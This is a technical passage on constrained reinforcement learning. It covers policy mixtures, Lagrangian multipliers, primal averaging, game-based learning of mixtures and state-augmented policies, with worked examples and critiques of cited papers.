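This policy mixture is optimal because both of its policies maximize the penalized reward at $\lambda^*$. The mixture's expected reward and cost are weighted averages of theirs, so it has the same penalized reward. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023) proves this as a lemma for control problems with a limit on the probability of failure. The mixture's expected cost is exactly $d$, so by the same argument as for long-run averages, no policy within the limit has a higher expected reward.

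Both policies have to come from the same jump. Suppose a search stops early, with $g_1$ from a penalty $\lambda_1$ and $g_2$ from a larger penalty $\lambda_2$. The maximum of the Lagrangian is never below the best feasible reward $V^*$, so

$$V^* \le V_r(g_1) - \lambda_1(K_1-d), \qquad V^* \le V_r(g_2) + \lambda_2(d-K_2).$$

Averaging the two inequalities with weights $q$ and $1-q$ shows that the mixture falls short of $V^*$ by at most

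$$(\lambda_2-\lambda_1)\,\frac{(K_1-d)(d-K_2)}{K_1-K_2}.$$

In the problem with four routes and a limit of 1, a penalty of 0 returns the fast route and a penalty of 5 returns the slow one. Mixing these two routes earns 5.5, while the optimum is 6.5. The bound on this loss is 3.75, and halving the interval between the penalties ten times brings the bound below 0.004.

The engineer can also find the jump exactly, by always trying the penalty at which the two current policies tie. The fast and slow routes tie at $(10-4)/(4-0) = 1.5$. At that penalty the solver returns the medium route, whose penalized reward is 6, while the other two have 4. Its cost of 2 is above the limit, so it replaces the fast route. The medium and slow routes tie at 2.5, where the solver finds nothing better than either of them. The search ends there with $\lambda^* = 2.5$ and $q = 1/2$. Each solve either ends the search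 or finds a new deterministic policy, so in a finite MDP an exact solver needs only finitely many. (If a new policy costs exactly $d$, it is optimal without any mixing.)

### Several limits

With $n$ limits, the weights come from a small linear program. Let policy $i$ on a list have expected reward $R_i$ and expected costs $C_{i1}, \dots, C_{in}$. The best mixture of the policies on the list solves

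$$\max_{q \ge 0}\; \sum_i q_i R_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i q_i C_{ij} \le d_j \;\text{ for every } j, \qquad \sum_i q_i = 1.$$

This program has $n + 1$ equations when the unused part of each limit is treated as a variable. By the same corner argument as for occupancy measures, $n + 1$ policies are enough, however long the list is, and one fewer is needed for each limit that the mixture does not fully use. If the list contains every deterministic policy, the mixtures cover the whole polytope of achievable rewards and costs, so no other policy within the limits can do better than the best mixture.

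The courier with two fast routes and two separate costs needs all three of its policies, but the monitoring problem, which also has two constraints, needs only two. With probability $2/3$ the agent alternates between $R_0$ and $R_1$, and with probability $1/3$ it goes to $R_2$ and stays there. Averaged over runs, it spends a third of its time in each place, though no single run meets both constraints. Because the agent remembers the result of its random draw, it needs only one, whereas a stationary policy has to randomize in all three places.

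Listing every deterministic policy is rarely practical, since 10 states with 4 actions each give more than a million. Column generation, a standard technique, starts from a short list of policies that can be mixed to meet the limits. A linear program finds the best mixture of these policies and a multiplier for each limit. The solver then looks for a policy that does better at those multipliers than any on the list. If it finds one, it adds the policy to the list and solves the program again. If none exists, the current mixture is optimal. With one limit, this is the same as the search over tie points.

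### One draw per episode or one per step

The equation for $q$ relies on the mixture's cost being the weighted average of its members' costs. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) proves this by conditioning on the coin flip. If the flip selects $g_1$, each state-action pair at each step has the same probability as under $g_1$, and likewise for $g_2$. Without conditioning on the flip, the probability is the weighted average of these two. The mixture's occupancy measure is therefore the same weighted average of its members' occupancy measures, and so is any quantity linear in it, including the cost.

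The proof fails if the agent tosses the coin again at every step, because it can then switch policies midway. Suppose an agent starts in state X, where it can stay or leave for good, and $\gamma = 0.9$. If it stays with probability $p$ at each step, its discounted share of time in X is

$$(1-\gamma)\left(1 + \gamma p + \gamma^2p^2 + \dots\right) = \frac{0.1}{1-0.9p}.$$

| Rule | Share of time in X |
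|---|---|
| Always stay | 1 |
| Leave at once | 0.10 |
| Pick one of these two per episode, with equal odds | 0.55 |
| Toss a fair coin at every step | 0.18 |
| Stay with probability 10/11 at every step | 0.55 |

If each agent draws a policy once per episode, half of the agents never leave X. If each agent tosses a coin at every step instead, only about one in a thousand is still in X after ten tosses. Under a limit of 0.45 on the share outside X, drawing once per episode would meet the limit exactly, while tossing at every step would give a share of 0.82.

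This is the error that Beutler and Ross warn of in their footnote on long-run averages.

An engineer who wants a stationary policy can still get one from the mixture by averaging the occupancy measures first. In the example, the pair "in X, stay" has an average share of $0.5 \cdot 1 = 0.5$, and "in X, leave" has $0.5 \cdot 0.1 = 0.05$. The policy that matches the mixture therefore stays with probability $0.5/0.55 = 10/11$. In general,

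$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\sum_i q_i\, \nu_i(s)\, \pi_i(a \mid s)}{\sum_i q_i\, \nu_i(s)},$$

where $\nu_i(s)$ is the share of time that policy $\pi_i$ spends in state $s$. The formula weights each policy by how often it visits the state as well as by how often the agent draws it. "Leave at once" has little influence in X because an agent that follows it is there for only one step. *Active Exploration via Experiment Design in Markov Chains* (2022) calls this conversion marginalization.

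The converted policy has the same expected reward and cost as the mixture, but it eventually leaves X in every run, whereas half of the mixture's runs never leave. The conversion requires the shares $\nu_i(s)$, which can be obtained from a model of the transitions or from simulated episodes. For long-run averages, the conversion can fail when some policies have several recurrent classes, as in the two-room example.

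*Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (2024) argues that mixing does not in general identify a single near-optimal policy, because the expected return is neither convex nor concave in the policy. This objection applies to averaging action probabilities. In an ordinary discounted MDP, averaging the occupancy measures and converting the result to a stationary policy avoids the problem. In a robust problem, where the constraint must hold under several possible transition models, this conversion gives a different stationary policy for each model, and a policy that matches the mixture under one model may not match it under another.

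### Averaging the policies of a training run

When a training program adjusts the multiplier, its run produces a sequence of policies with the right average cost. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues suggest recovering an optimal policy from this sequence by "primal averaging". They define

$$\bar\pi_K = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\pi(\lambda_k),$$

where $\pi(\lambda_k)$ is the policy that maximizes the Lagrangian at the $k$-th multiplier, and they propose drawing actions from $\bar\pi_K$. They claim that for large enough $K$, the resulting sequence has the same long-run properties as the original run. But the formula averages action probabilities, and an agent that draws actions from $\bar\pi_K$ randomizes afresh at every step, so the claim does not hold in general.

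The machine with a long-run fuel limit of 0.25 units per step is a counterexample. "Always fast" is optimal when the penalty is below the critical value of 1, and "always slow" is optimal when it is above 1. Always running fast burns 0.5 units per step and always running slow burns none, so the two policies miss the limit by 0.25 in opposite directions. The multiplier therefore moves up and down by equal steps, and the machine follows each policy half of the time, burning 0.25 units per step on average. Averaging the action probabilities instead gives a policy that chooses fast or slow with equal probability at every cool step. This policy burns $1/3$ units per step, which exceeds the limit.

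The claim also fails for the monitoring problem. Suppose the agent alternates between $R_0$ and $R_1$ in a third of the epochs, alternates between $R_0$ and $R_2$ in another third, stays in $R_1$ for a sixth, and stays in $R_2$ for the remaining sixth. It then spends a third of its time in each place. Three of these four policies leave $R_1$ whenever the agent is there, so $\bar\pi_K$ leaves it with probability $5/6$, and the same holds for $R_2$. Under $\bar\pi_K$ the agent spends about 45 percent of its time in $R_0$ and about 27 percent in each of the other places, which violates both requirements. Every other division of the epochs among these four policies that gives each place a third of the time also fails.

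In support of their claim, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues cite work on averaging the solutions that subgradient methods produce for convex problems. A constrained MDP is convex in the occupancy measure but not in the policy, so the average to take is that of the occupancy measures. To get it, the agent draws $k$ at random from 0 to $K-1$ at the start of an episode and follows $\pi(\lambda_k)$ throughout. *Double Duality* (2024) confirms that such a uniform draw has the average of the $K$ occupancy measures. The two kinds of average agree if every policy in the run visits each state equally often. This is true of the courier, who makes one decision per episode. (The formula and the claim are from the first version of the paper, dated February 2021. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues revised it in September 2023.)

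### Learning a mixture as a repeated game

If the transition probabilities are unknown, a learning algorithm can build the mixture by playing a game against itself. One player picks policies and the other picks multipliers. Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, repeat the following steps, given here for a reward to be maximized:

1. The solver finds a policy $\pi_t$ that maximizes $r - \lambda_t c$.
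2. The algorithm adds $\pi_t$ to a mixture $\hat\pi$ that gives every policy so far the same weight.
3. It estimates the mixture's reward and cost and stops if a test shows that the mixture is close enough to optimal.
4. Otherwise, an online learning rule sets $\lambda_{t+1}$ from the costs seen so far.

The online rule must have no regret, meaning that its average result approaches that of the best fixed $\lambda$ in hindsight. The dual update has no regret if it keeps $\lambda$ bounded and its step size suits the length of the run.

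Let $\lambda$ range from 0 to some $B$ above $\lambda^*$, and let $\rho_T$ be the average regret after $T$ rounds. Each $\pi_t$ maximizes the Lagrangian at $\lambda_t$, so $L(\pi_t,\lambda_t)$ is at least $V^*$, and

$$V^* \;\le\; \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T} L(\pi_t,\lambda_t) \;\le\; \min_{0\le\lambda\le B} L(\hat\pi,\lambda) + \rho_T.$$

The right-hand inequality relies on the Lagrangian of a mixture being the average of its members' Lagrangians, which is true for one draw per episode. Setting $\lambda = 0$ shows that the mixture has a reward of at least $V^* - \rho_T$. Let $x$ be the amount by which its cost exceeds the limit. Its reward is at most $V^* + \lambda^* x$, since otherwise its Lagrangian at $\lambda^*$ would exceed the maximum. Setting $\lambda = B$ then gives $x \le \rho_T/(B-\lambda^*)$. As the regret goes to zero, the mixture approaches the optimum even if the individual policies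 keep alternating between meeting and exceeding the limit.

The stopping test does not require $V^*$. It compares the best Lagrangian value at the average multiplier, which is at least $V^*$, with the mixture's Lagrangian value at the worst multiplier in the range, which is at most $V^*$. For $m$ limits and a largest cost of $G$, Le and colleagues prove that the difference falls to $\omega$ within

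$$\frac{16\,B^2G^2\ln(m+1)}{\omega^2}$$

rounds. For the courier with $B = 3$, $G = 4$ and $\omega = 0.1$, this is about 160,000 rounds, each with a complete solve, while the search over tie points needs three solves. The formula is a worst-case bound, and in the courier's cycle of four episodes the average is already exact after one cycle.

Le and colleagues study the batch setting, in which the algorithm has a fixed set of recorded transitions and cannot try out new policies. Both the solver and the cost estimates rely on regression over these data. Their main theorem bounds the total error if the data cover the relevant states well enough and the regression model is rich enough. They conclude that a large $B$ keeps the overrun small, but one term in their bound on the overrun never drops below $2G$, because its numerator grows with $B$. The inequality above does support their conclusion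 if the cost estimates are accurate.

The algorithm was tested on two tasks. In FrozenLake, an agent crosses an 8-by-8 grid with holes, and its cost for falling into a hole was limited to 0.1. From 5,000 recorded trajectories, the algorithm learned a mixture that stayed within the limit and reached the goal as reliably as an agent trained online without a limit. Since the limit did not reduce the agent's reward, this task does not test whether mixing is necessary.

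CarRacing is a harder task, in which the agent sees 96-by-96-pixel images, chooses among 12 actions and has to drive fast while limiting both its braking and its distance from the centre of the lane. Le and colleagues used about 1,500 trajectories with 94,000 transitions, and set each limit to 75 percent of the level reached by an agent trained without limits. The mixture broke the braking limit in the first few rounds, then met both limits and drove about as well as the unconstrained agent. They also gave the multipliers their algorithm had found to a batch method with a fixed penalty, which drove well but exceeded the limits by an unacceptable amount. A fixed penalty would be expected to give this result, but the batch method also used a different solver, so the penalty may not be the only cause.

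*Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints* (Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues, 2019) extends the game to more general requirements. Its algorithm, ApproPO, records several measurements per step, such as distance travelled or rocks hit, and looks for a mixture whose expected totals lie in a given convex set. The multiplier player picks a direction $\lambda$ in which the mixture is still outside the set, and the solver maximizes the reward $-\lambda \cdot z$, where $z$ is the vector of measurements. To maximize a reward under limits, one also requires a minimum reward and finds the highest feasible minimum by bisection.

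After $T$ rounds, the mixture's distance from the set exceeds the smallest possible distance by at most about $M/\bigl((1-\gamma)\sqrt{T}\bigr)$ plus the errors of the solver and the estimates. Here $M$ bounds the length of $z$. With $M = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, reducing the first term to 0.1 takes a million rounds.

In practice ApproPO needed far less. Miryoosefi and colleagues tested it on a small grid where a Mars rover must reach a goal without hitting rocks. The discounted probability of hitting a rock had to be at most 0.2 and the reward at least $-0.17$. Over 25 runs, ApproPO met the safety limit after about 8,000 steps in the environment and earned about as much reward as the primal-dual method of Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, so mixing brought no visible gain on this task. ApproPO could also keep the rover's visits within a distance of 0.12 of a uniform distribution over part of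 the grid, a diversity requirement that the other method cannot handle. A mixture can satisfy this requirement on average even if each of its policies always takes the same path.

### Storing and pruning the policies

A run of $T$ rounds produces up to $T$ policies, and the agent needs access to all of them. The networks in the rover experiment had 8,704 parameters each, so a thousand of them take up about 17 megabytes at two bytes per parameter. At the same precision, a hundred networks with a billion parameters each take up 200 gigabytes. The computation per action does not increase, because the agent runs only one network in each episode.

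Averaging the policies' parameters into one network does not reproduce the mixture. Suppose the courier's policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and takes the fast route with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. At $\theta = 10$ the courier almost always takes the fast route, and at $\theta = -10$ almost always the slow one. Averaging these two values with weights $1/4$ and $3/4$ gives $\theta = -5$, so the courier takes the fast route with probability 0.007 instead of 0.25.

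Averaging the parameters of two networks with hidden units can produce a different function even when both networks compute the same one. For example, the function $f(x) = x$ can be written as $\max(0,x) - \max(0,-x)$, which takes two hidden units with input weights $1$ and $-1$ and output weights $1$ and $-1$. Swapping the two units changes the order of the weights but not the function. Averaging the two versions makes every weight zero, so the output is always zero. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out that their formula averages policies, not parameters, and that finding one set of parameters for the average policy is itself a hard problem.

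The number of stored policies is often much smaller than the number of rounds, because the same policies recur. Miryoosefi and colleagues keep a cache of earlier policies with their estimated measurements. When the multipliers change, the algorithm first checks whether a cached policy is good enough for the new reward. This takes only a multiplication per policy, since the penalized reward is linear in the measurements. The algorithm trains a new policy only if no cached policy is good enough, and it starts training from the best one in the cache.

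After training, the linear program for the weights can reduce the set to $n + 1$ policies. If the uniform mixture meets the limits, the reduced mixture has at least as much reward by the same estimates, because uniform weights are feasible in the program. The program can also correct for a poor start. If the courier's run begins at $\lambda = 0$ with $\eta = 0.1$, 10 of its first 25 trips are fast, and a uniform mixture of these trips has a cost of 1.6. The program gives "always fast" a weight of $1/4$, which lowers the cost to 1. But it also tends to select policies whose costs the engineer has underestimated, so the selected policies need a fresh evaluation.

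Le and colleagues suggest that users who want a single deterministic policy pick the one in the mixture with the best estimates. This brings back the original problem, because each policy in the mixture maximizes the reward for some fixed penalty. In the problem with four routes and a limit of 1, the only feasible choice, apart from ties, is again "always slow".

The engineer can also train one randomized network to imitate the mixture. The engineer runs the mixture, drawing one policy per episode, records the states and actions, and weights step $t$ by $\gamma^t$. The network is then trained to maximize the weighted average of $\ln \pi(a \mid s)$ over the records. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the maximizer is $\nu(s,a)/\nu(s)$, where $\nu$ is the mixture's occupancy measure. This is the conversion formula again, and it gives the agent in X a probability of $10/11$ for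 staying. In practice the imitation is approximate, and small errors can add up over a long episode, so the engineer has to check the new policy's cost against the limit.

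## Adding the multiplier to the state

A mixture draws one policy at the start of each episode, but many tasks have no episodes. A monitoring robot or a network controller runs continuously, so it would draw once and follow the same policy forever. The limits would then hold on average over many robots, but a single robot could break them for its whole working life. In the optimal mixture for the monitoring problem, one run in three ends up in $R_2$ and never leaves.

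An agent that runs for a long time can switch between policies. The courier did this during training, when the dual update made it repeat a cycle of one fast trip and three slow ones, at exactly the right average cost. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose to keep the update running after training. The agent then needs a good policy for every multiplier the update may produce, so they make the multiplier part of the state.

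### Training and deployment

The policy $\pi(s,\lambda)$ takes the ordinary state and the multiplier as inputs. Training repeats three steps:

1. Sample a state $s$ and a multiplier $\lambda$ from a chosen range.
2. Form the penalized reward $r - \lambda(c - d)$.
3. Improve the policy with any reinforcement learning algorithm, so that $\pi(\cdot,\lambda)$ maximizes the long-run average of this reward.

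Training samples $\lambda$ instead of using the dual update. Each sampled value defines an ordinary MDP with a fixed penalty, so one network learns a family of fixed-penalty policies. In this family, the courier takes the fast route if $\lambda < 1.5$ and the slow route if $\lambda > 1.5$.

During deployment, the network is fixed, but the agent keeps updating the multiplier. It divides time into epochs of $T_0$ steps, starts with $\lambda_0 = 0$, and acts with $\pi(s_t,\lambda_k)$ throughout epoch $k$. At the end of the epoch, it applies the dual update, using the epoch's average cost $\hat c_k$ in place of the expected cost $V_c(\pi_k)$. If there are several limits, each has its own multiplier and update.

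Since the limit $d$ only adds the constant $\lambda d$ to the long-run average, it matters only in the deployment update. An engineer can therefore tighten or relax the limit without retraining, as long as the multipliers for the new limit lie within the range sampled in training.

### What the theorem guarantees

Theorem 1 of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues assumes that the agent has an exact maximizer $\pi(\cdot,\lambda)$ for every multiplier, and three further things:

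- Some policy meets every limit with room to spare.
- No step's cost differs from its limit by more than a constant $B$.
- The average cost over an epoch is an unbiased estimate of the current policy's long-run average cost.

Then, with probability one, the long-run average cost of the run is within every limit. The expected long-run average reward is at least

$$V^* - \frac{\eta B^2}{2},$$

where $V^*$ is the best reward within the limits.

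The argument for feasibility uses the running total of overruns from the dual update. If the average overrun stayed above some positive amount, the multiplier would grow without bound. But when the multiplier is very large, a policy that maximizes the penalized reward must have a cost below the limit, because some policy with a cost strictly below the limit exists. A large multiplier therefore tends to fall again, and the average overrun per step shrinks to zero.

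The bound on the reward comes from the square of the multiplier. Take a single limit, and let $x_k = \hat c_k - d$ be the overrun in epoch $k$. The update adds $\eta x_k$ to the multiplier and cuts it off at zero, so squaring gives

$$\lambda_{k+1}^2 \le \lambda_k^2 + 2\eta\lambda_k x_k + \eta^2B^2.$$

Adding this up over $K$ epochs and using $\lambda_K^2 \ge 0$ gives

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\lambda_k x_k \;\ge\; -\frac{\eta B^2}{2} - \frac{\lambda_0^2}{2\eta K}.$$

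Each policy maximizes the Lagrangian at its own multiplier, so its reward is at least $V^* + \lambda_k\,(V_c(\pi_k) - d)$. Since $x_k$ is an unbiased estimate of the overrun in this expression, the average expected reward is at least $V^*$ plus the expectation of the left side above, and the last term vanishes as $K$ grows. (With several limits, $B$ has to bound the length of the whole vector of overruns. The theorem bounds each overrun separately, but its proof uses the stronger condition.)

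For the courier, $B = 3$, so a step size of $\eta = 0.1$ guarantees a reward of at least $5.5 - 0.45 = 5.05$. The actual cycle of one fast and three slow trips earns the full 5.5.

The guarantee covers the trajectory of an agent that keeps updating its multiplier, but not any individual policy $\pi(\cdot,\lambda_k)$. Stopping the update at some $k$ brings back a fixed penalty, and Calvo-Fullana and colleagues stress that one cannot expect the resulting policy to be nearly optimal.

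The assumption that epoch averages are unbiased is the least realistic of the three. It holds for the courier, because each trip starts afresh, but not for a monitoring agent that is in $R_2$ when its policy changes to "stay in $R_1$". The agent needs two steps to reach $R_1$, so it spends only 8 steps of a 10-step epoch there, although its long-run share of time there is 1. For such cases, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give a second version of the theorem, which requires epochs long enough to make the bias small and a dual function that rises steeply enough far from the optimal multipliers.

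### Memory in place of chance

In the monitoring problem, the agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of $R_1$ and $R_2$. If the update never hits zero and the multipliers start at zero, then

$$\lambda_{i,k} = \frac{\eta}{T_0}\left(\frac{kT_0}{3} - \text{steps spent in } R_i \text{ so far}\right).$$

The multiplier is a constant times the number of steps by which the agent is behind at $R_i$. It records the accumulated shortfall, and the agent changes its behaviour when the shortfall becomes large enough. Cutting the multiplier off at zero limits the credit the agent can build up by visiting a place more than required.

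This memory can do the work of a coin. Consider the repeating schedule

$$R_0,\; R_1,\; R_1,\; R_0,\; R_2,\; R_2.$$

Every move in this schedule is allowed, and the agent spends two steps out of six in each place. The schedule therefore meets both requirements and gives $R_0$ the largest possible share, without any randomization. No deterministic policy that depends only on the place could follow it, because the agent sometimes goes from $R_0$ to $R_1$ and sometimes to $R_2$. One bit of memory is enough, since each place occurs twice in the cycle.

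The dual update can produce this schedule by itself. If the agent updates its multipliers after every step ($T_0 = 1$) with $\eta = 0.03$, a multiplier falls by 0.02 when the agent is in the corresponding place and rises by 0.01 otherwise. At each step the agent follows a policy that is optimal for the current multipliers. If the larger multiplier is above 1, the agent goes to the corresponding place and stays there. If both are below 1, it alternates between $R_0$ and the place with the larger multiplier.

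| Step | Place | $\lambda_1$ | $\lambda_2$ | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $R_0$ | 1.005 | 0.972 | Go to $R_1$ |
| 2 | $R_1$ | 1.015 | 0.982 | Stay |
| 3 | $R_1$ | 0.995 | 0.992 | Return to $R_0$ |
| 4 | $R_0$ | 0.975 | 1.002 | Go to $R_2$ |
| 5 | $R_2$ | 0.985 | 1.012 | Stay |
| 6 | $R_2$ | 0.995 | 0.992 | Return to $R_0$ |
| 7 | $R_0$ | 1.005 | 0.972 | Go to $R_1$ |

Step 7 repeats step 1, so the cycle continues forever. The averages are exactly right even though one-step epochs violate the theorem's third assumption.

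A randomized policy with the same long-run shares fluctuates much more than the schedule. If the agent tosses a fair coin at every step, the number of steps it spends in $R_1$ out of 10,000 typically differs from a third of the total by about 70. Under the schedule, the number of steps in $R_1$ or $R_2$ never differs from a third of the total by more than $4/3$.

### Experiments on monitoring

The comparison run on the three-place problem, in which the policy switched as soon as the multiplier for $R_1$ crossed 1, used this method with epochs of 10 steps and $\eta = 0.5$. With these settings, $\lambda_1$ reaches 1 when the agent is 20 steps behind at $R_1$. The agent then stays in $R_1$ until the shortfall has fallen again. It spends an average of a third of its time in $R_1$ over the whole run, but not in any single one of the last 20 epochs, which Calvo-Fullana and colleagues plot.

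In their second, larger task, an agent moves around a 10-by-10 square and has to spend at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 percent of its time in four separate regions. There is no other reward. Training took a million policy-gradient iterations with rollouts of 20 steps. When one region's multiplier is 5 and the others are zero, the trained agent heads for that region from anywhere in the square. When two regions have large multipliers, it moves to either of them.

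In deployment, the agent updated its multipliers after every step, with $\eta = 0.01$. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues made 100 independent runs of 200,000 steps. Every run met all four requirements, which leave half of the agent's time free, and on average the agent spent well over the required time in each region. The results show that a network can learn useful policies for many combinations of four multipliers, and that the running update can coordinate those policies. Because the task has no reward to maximize, the experiment does not measure how much reward the method loses.

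### Buildings that share a power grid

*Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, May 2026) compares augmentation with a large number of fixed penalties in a simulation of seven buildings with solar panels and batteries. Each building's agent observes the building's demand, its battery charge and the price of electricity. The agent decides how much energy to take from the grid and the battery, and it can postpone part of the demand. The agents minimize spending on electricity, subject to two kinds of constraint. The average grid use of all buildings together may be at most 27 percent of peak demand, and each building's average unmet demand must be zero, so that it eventually serves whatever it postpones.

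To test fixed penalties, Amaya-Corredor and colleagues trained 414 agents without augmentation, each with a different pair of penalties. The penalty on grid use ranged from 0 to 15, and the penalty on unmet demand from $-8$ to 20. The second penalty can be negative because unmet demand must equal zero, so serving demand too early also counts as a deviation. They counted a pair as feasible if mean grid use stayed within the limit and total postponed demand did not keep growing or shrinking.

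Only 7 of the 414 pairs were feasible, with penalties of 6 to 15 on grid use and 8 to 20 on unmet demand. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues scored the pairs on these two tests alone, so the comparison doesn't show how much the feasible agents spent on electricity. The pattern of successes also suggests that the results were partly due to luck. At a grid penalty of 13, unmet-demand penalties of 15 and 20 were feasible, but none in between were. With exact solvers, raising the penalty on unmet demand never increases expected unmet demand, so it should have been stable at the penalties in between too. There was only one agent per pair, so some failures may be due to the training run rather than the penalties.

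Two policies were enough for the augmented version, one for buildings with normal demand and one for buildings with double demand. Training sampled the grid multiplier between 0 and 15 and the demand multiplier between $-25$ and 25. In all ten deployment runs of 3,000 steps, the buildings met the grid limit and postponed demand did not build up. Average use was 44.9 kWh, against a limit of 47.1 kWh. The same policies also worked at limits of 30, 40 and 50 percent of peak demand, but not at 20 percent, where unmet demand kept growing.

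Amaya-Corredor and colleagues also trained four standard multi-agent methods using one of the seven feasible pairs, with both penalties set to 8. Two clearly exceeded the grid limit. The other two stayed near it and spent about as much on electricity as the augmented agents, so augmentation improved reliability but not cost. Using the fixed pair would also require finding it first, which took 414 training runs in this study.

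Augmentation alone was not enough. Each building updates its own copy of the grid multiplier from its own grid use, then averages it with its neighbours' copies. When Amaya-Corredor and colleagues switched off the averaging, the multipliers of the two buildings with double demand rose to the cap of 15. Total grid use still met the limit, but only because the buildings kept postponing demand.

The buildings also left about 5 percent of the grid limit unused. If a multiplier starts at zero and is never cut off there, average use ends up at the limit or slightly above it. The cut-off must therefore have discarded some unused allowance, which the buildings might have used to lower their bills.

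The theory in this study does not explain why fixed penalties should fail. To bound the overrun, Amaya-Corredor and colleagues assume that each agent's expected grid use changes continuously with the multiplier, which they argue is natural for neural networks. But if expected use moves continuously from above the limit to below it as the multiplier changes, some fixed multiplier meets the limit exactly. The courier's exact maximizer violates this assumption because its cost jumps from 4 to 0. The 414 runs are good evidence that suitable fixed penalties are hard to find in this task, but weak evidence that none would be optimal.

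### Adding the accumulated cost

If the multiplier is essentially a record of past overruns, one could put the record itself into the state. Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023) do this for tasks with finite episodes in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*. Their agent observes the cost $C$ it has accumulated since the start of the episode. If the total exceeds the limit $d$, the agent pays $\lambda$ times the whole total, and otherwise it pays nothing. It therefore maximizes

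$$\mathbb{E}[\text{reward}] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[C_{\text{end}}\,\mathbf{1}\{C_{\text{end}} > d\}\bigr],$$

where $C_{\text{end}}$ is the total at the end of the episode and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is one if the episode exceeds the limit and zero otherwise.

This is an ordinary MDP on a larger state space, so it has a deterministic optimal policy. For a limit on expected cost, Theorem 3.5 of Jiang and colleagues guarantees that the solution is feasible once

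$$\lambda \ge \frac{\Psi^* - \bar\Psi}{\varphi^*}.$$

Here $\Psi^*$ is the best reward without the limit, $\bar\Psi$ is the best reward of a policy that stays within the limit in every episode, and $\varphi^*$ is $d$ minus the most that episodes within the limit can contribute to expected cost. The theorem does not guarantee that the solution is optimal. For the courier it is not, because the threshold is $(10-4)/1 = 6$, and at this penalty the courier always takes the slow route.

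How much reward the agent loses depends on how many decisions it makes per episode. Suppose an episode is a working day, and the courier's cost per trip must average at most 1 over the day.

| Trips per day | Daily limit | Fast trips at a large penalty | Reward per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 10 | 10 | 2 | 5.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 25 | 5.5 |

The randomized optimum is 5.5 per trip in every row. With 100 trips, the courier can reach this optimum without tossing a coin, because it knows how much of the day's allowance is left. With one trip, the accumulated cost is always zero when the courier decides, so observing it doesn't help.

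Jiang and colleagues also change the penalty to handle other constraints, such as a limit on the probability of exceeding $d$. They prove that the solution for each $\lambda$ is optimal for some permitted probability, but the engineer cannot choose which probability. If the one-trip courier may exceed the limit with probability $1/4$, it should take the fast route a quarter of the time, but no value of $\lambda$ produces that policy.

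In one experiment by Jiang and colleagues, an agent crosses an 8-by-8 grid with pits, and its expected cost may be at most 2. Two versions of their method met this limit after about 1,000 training episodes, while one competing method had more than twice the permitted cost and another never met the limit. Their algorithms start with a large penalty and lower it by 5 percent whenever no recent episode has exceeded the limit, down to a set minimum. They acknowledge that the starting value and the minimum may need tuning for each environment.

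### A cumulative account that never resets

Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, keep one account for the whole life of the agent. (CMDP stands for constrained MDP.) Their state includes $z_t$, the total overrun so far, which becomes negative when the agent has stayed below the limit. The reward at each step is

$$r(s_t,a_t) + \Phi(z_t) - \Phi(z_{t+1}).$$

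The function $\Phi$ is zero for $z \le 0$, grows as $\Lambda z^2/(2W)$ up to $z = W$, and then increases linearly with slope $\Lambda$. Over a run of $T$ steps, the differences in $\Phi$ cancel except for the last term, so the agent receives its ordinary total reward minus $\Phi(z_{T+1})$, a single penalty for the final overrun.

Suppose the courier makes 10,000 trips and $\Phi(z) = z^2/40$ in the relevant range. Each additional fast trip earns 6 more and raises the final overrun by 4, so it is worthwhile as long as another unit of overrun adds less than 1.5 to the charge. The slope of $\Phi$ is $z/20$, which reaches 1.5 at $z = 30$. The courier therefore takes 2,507 or 2,508 fast trips, where the limit allows 2,500, and its average cost is about 1.003. This works because the charge applies to the balance of all trips. A squared charge on each separate trip could not achieve the same result.

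The slope of $\Phi$ at the current overrun acts as the multiplier. For $z \le W$, it equals $(\Lambda/W)\,z$, the multiplier that the dual update would produce with one-step epochs and $\eta = \Lambda/W$. But the policy of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues is chosen as if the current multiplier were permanent, while the agent of Yu and colleagues plans over many steps and accounts for how its actions will change $z$.

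Yu and colleagues chose this design because their agent learns the transition probabilities while it acts. If a multiplier changes during learning, the reward function changes too, and the agent has to update its value estimates to match. On the augmented state, the reward function stays the same, so methods for learning unconstrained MDPs apply with few changes. The agent always takes the action with the highest estimated value, without randomizing. With high probability, its lost reward and total overrun after $T$ steps are both of order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, so the per-step averages shrink like $1/\sqrt T$. The inequalities behind Theorem 1 give the same rate over $K$ epochs with a step size of $\eta = 1/\sqrt K$, but only for an agent that has already learned the policies.

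The result of Yu et al. requires finitely many states and an agent that knows the rewards and costs in advance and knows how far below the limit some policy can stay. The planning table has an entry for every combination of state, action and possible value of $z$, and the total computation grows as $T^{5/2}$. Jiang et al. and Calvo-Fullana et al. instead use function approximation, which scales to larger problems but has weaker guarantees.

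### What the method requires in deployment

Unlike an ordinary policy, an augmented policy needs its cost to be measured while it runs, because the multiplier update uses the cost of each epoch. Fuel use or time spent in a region is easy to measure. Harm that becomes known months later or only after an inspection is much harder to measure, and until then the agent acts on an outdated multiplier. If a sensor reports only half of the true cost, the update keeps the reported cost within the limit, but the true cost can be twice the limit.

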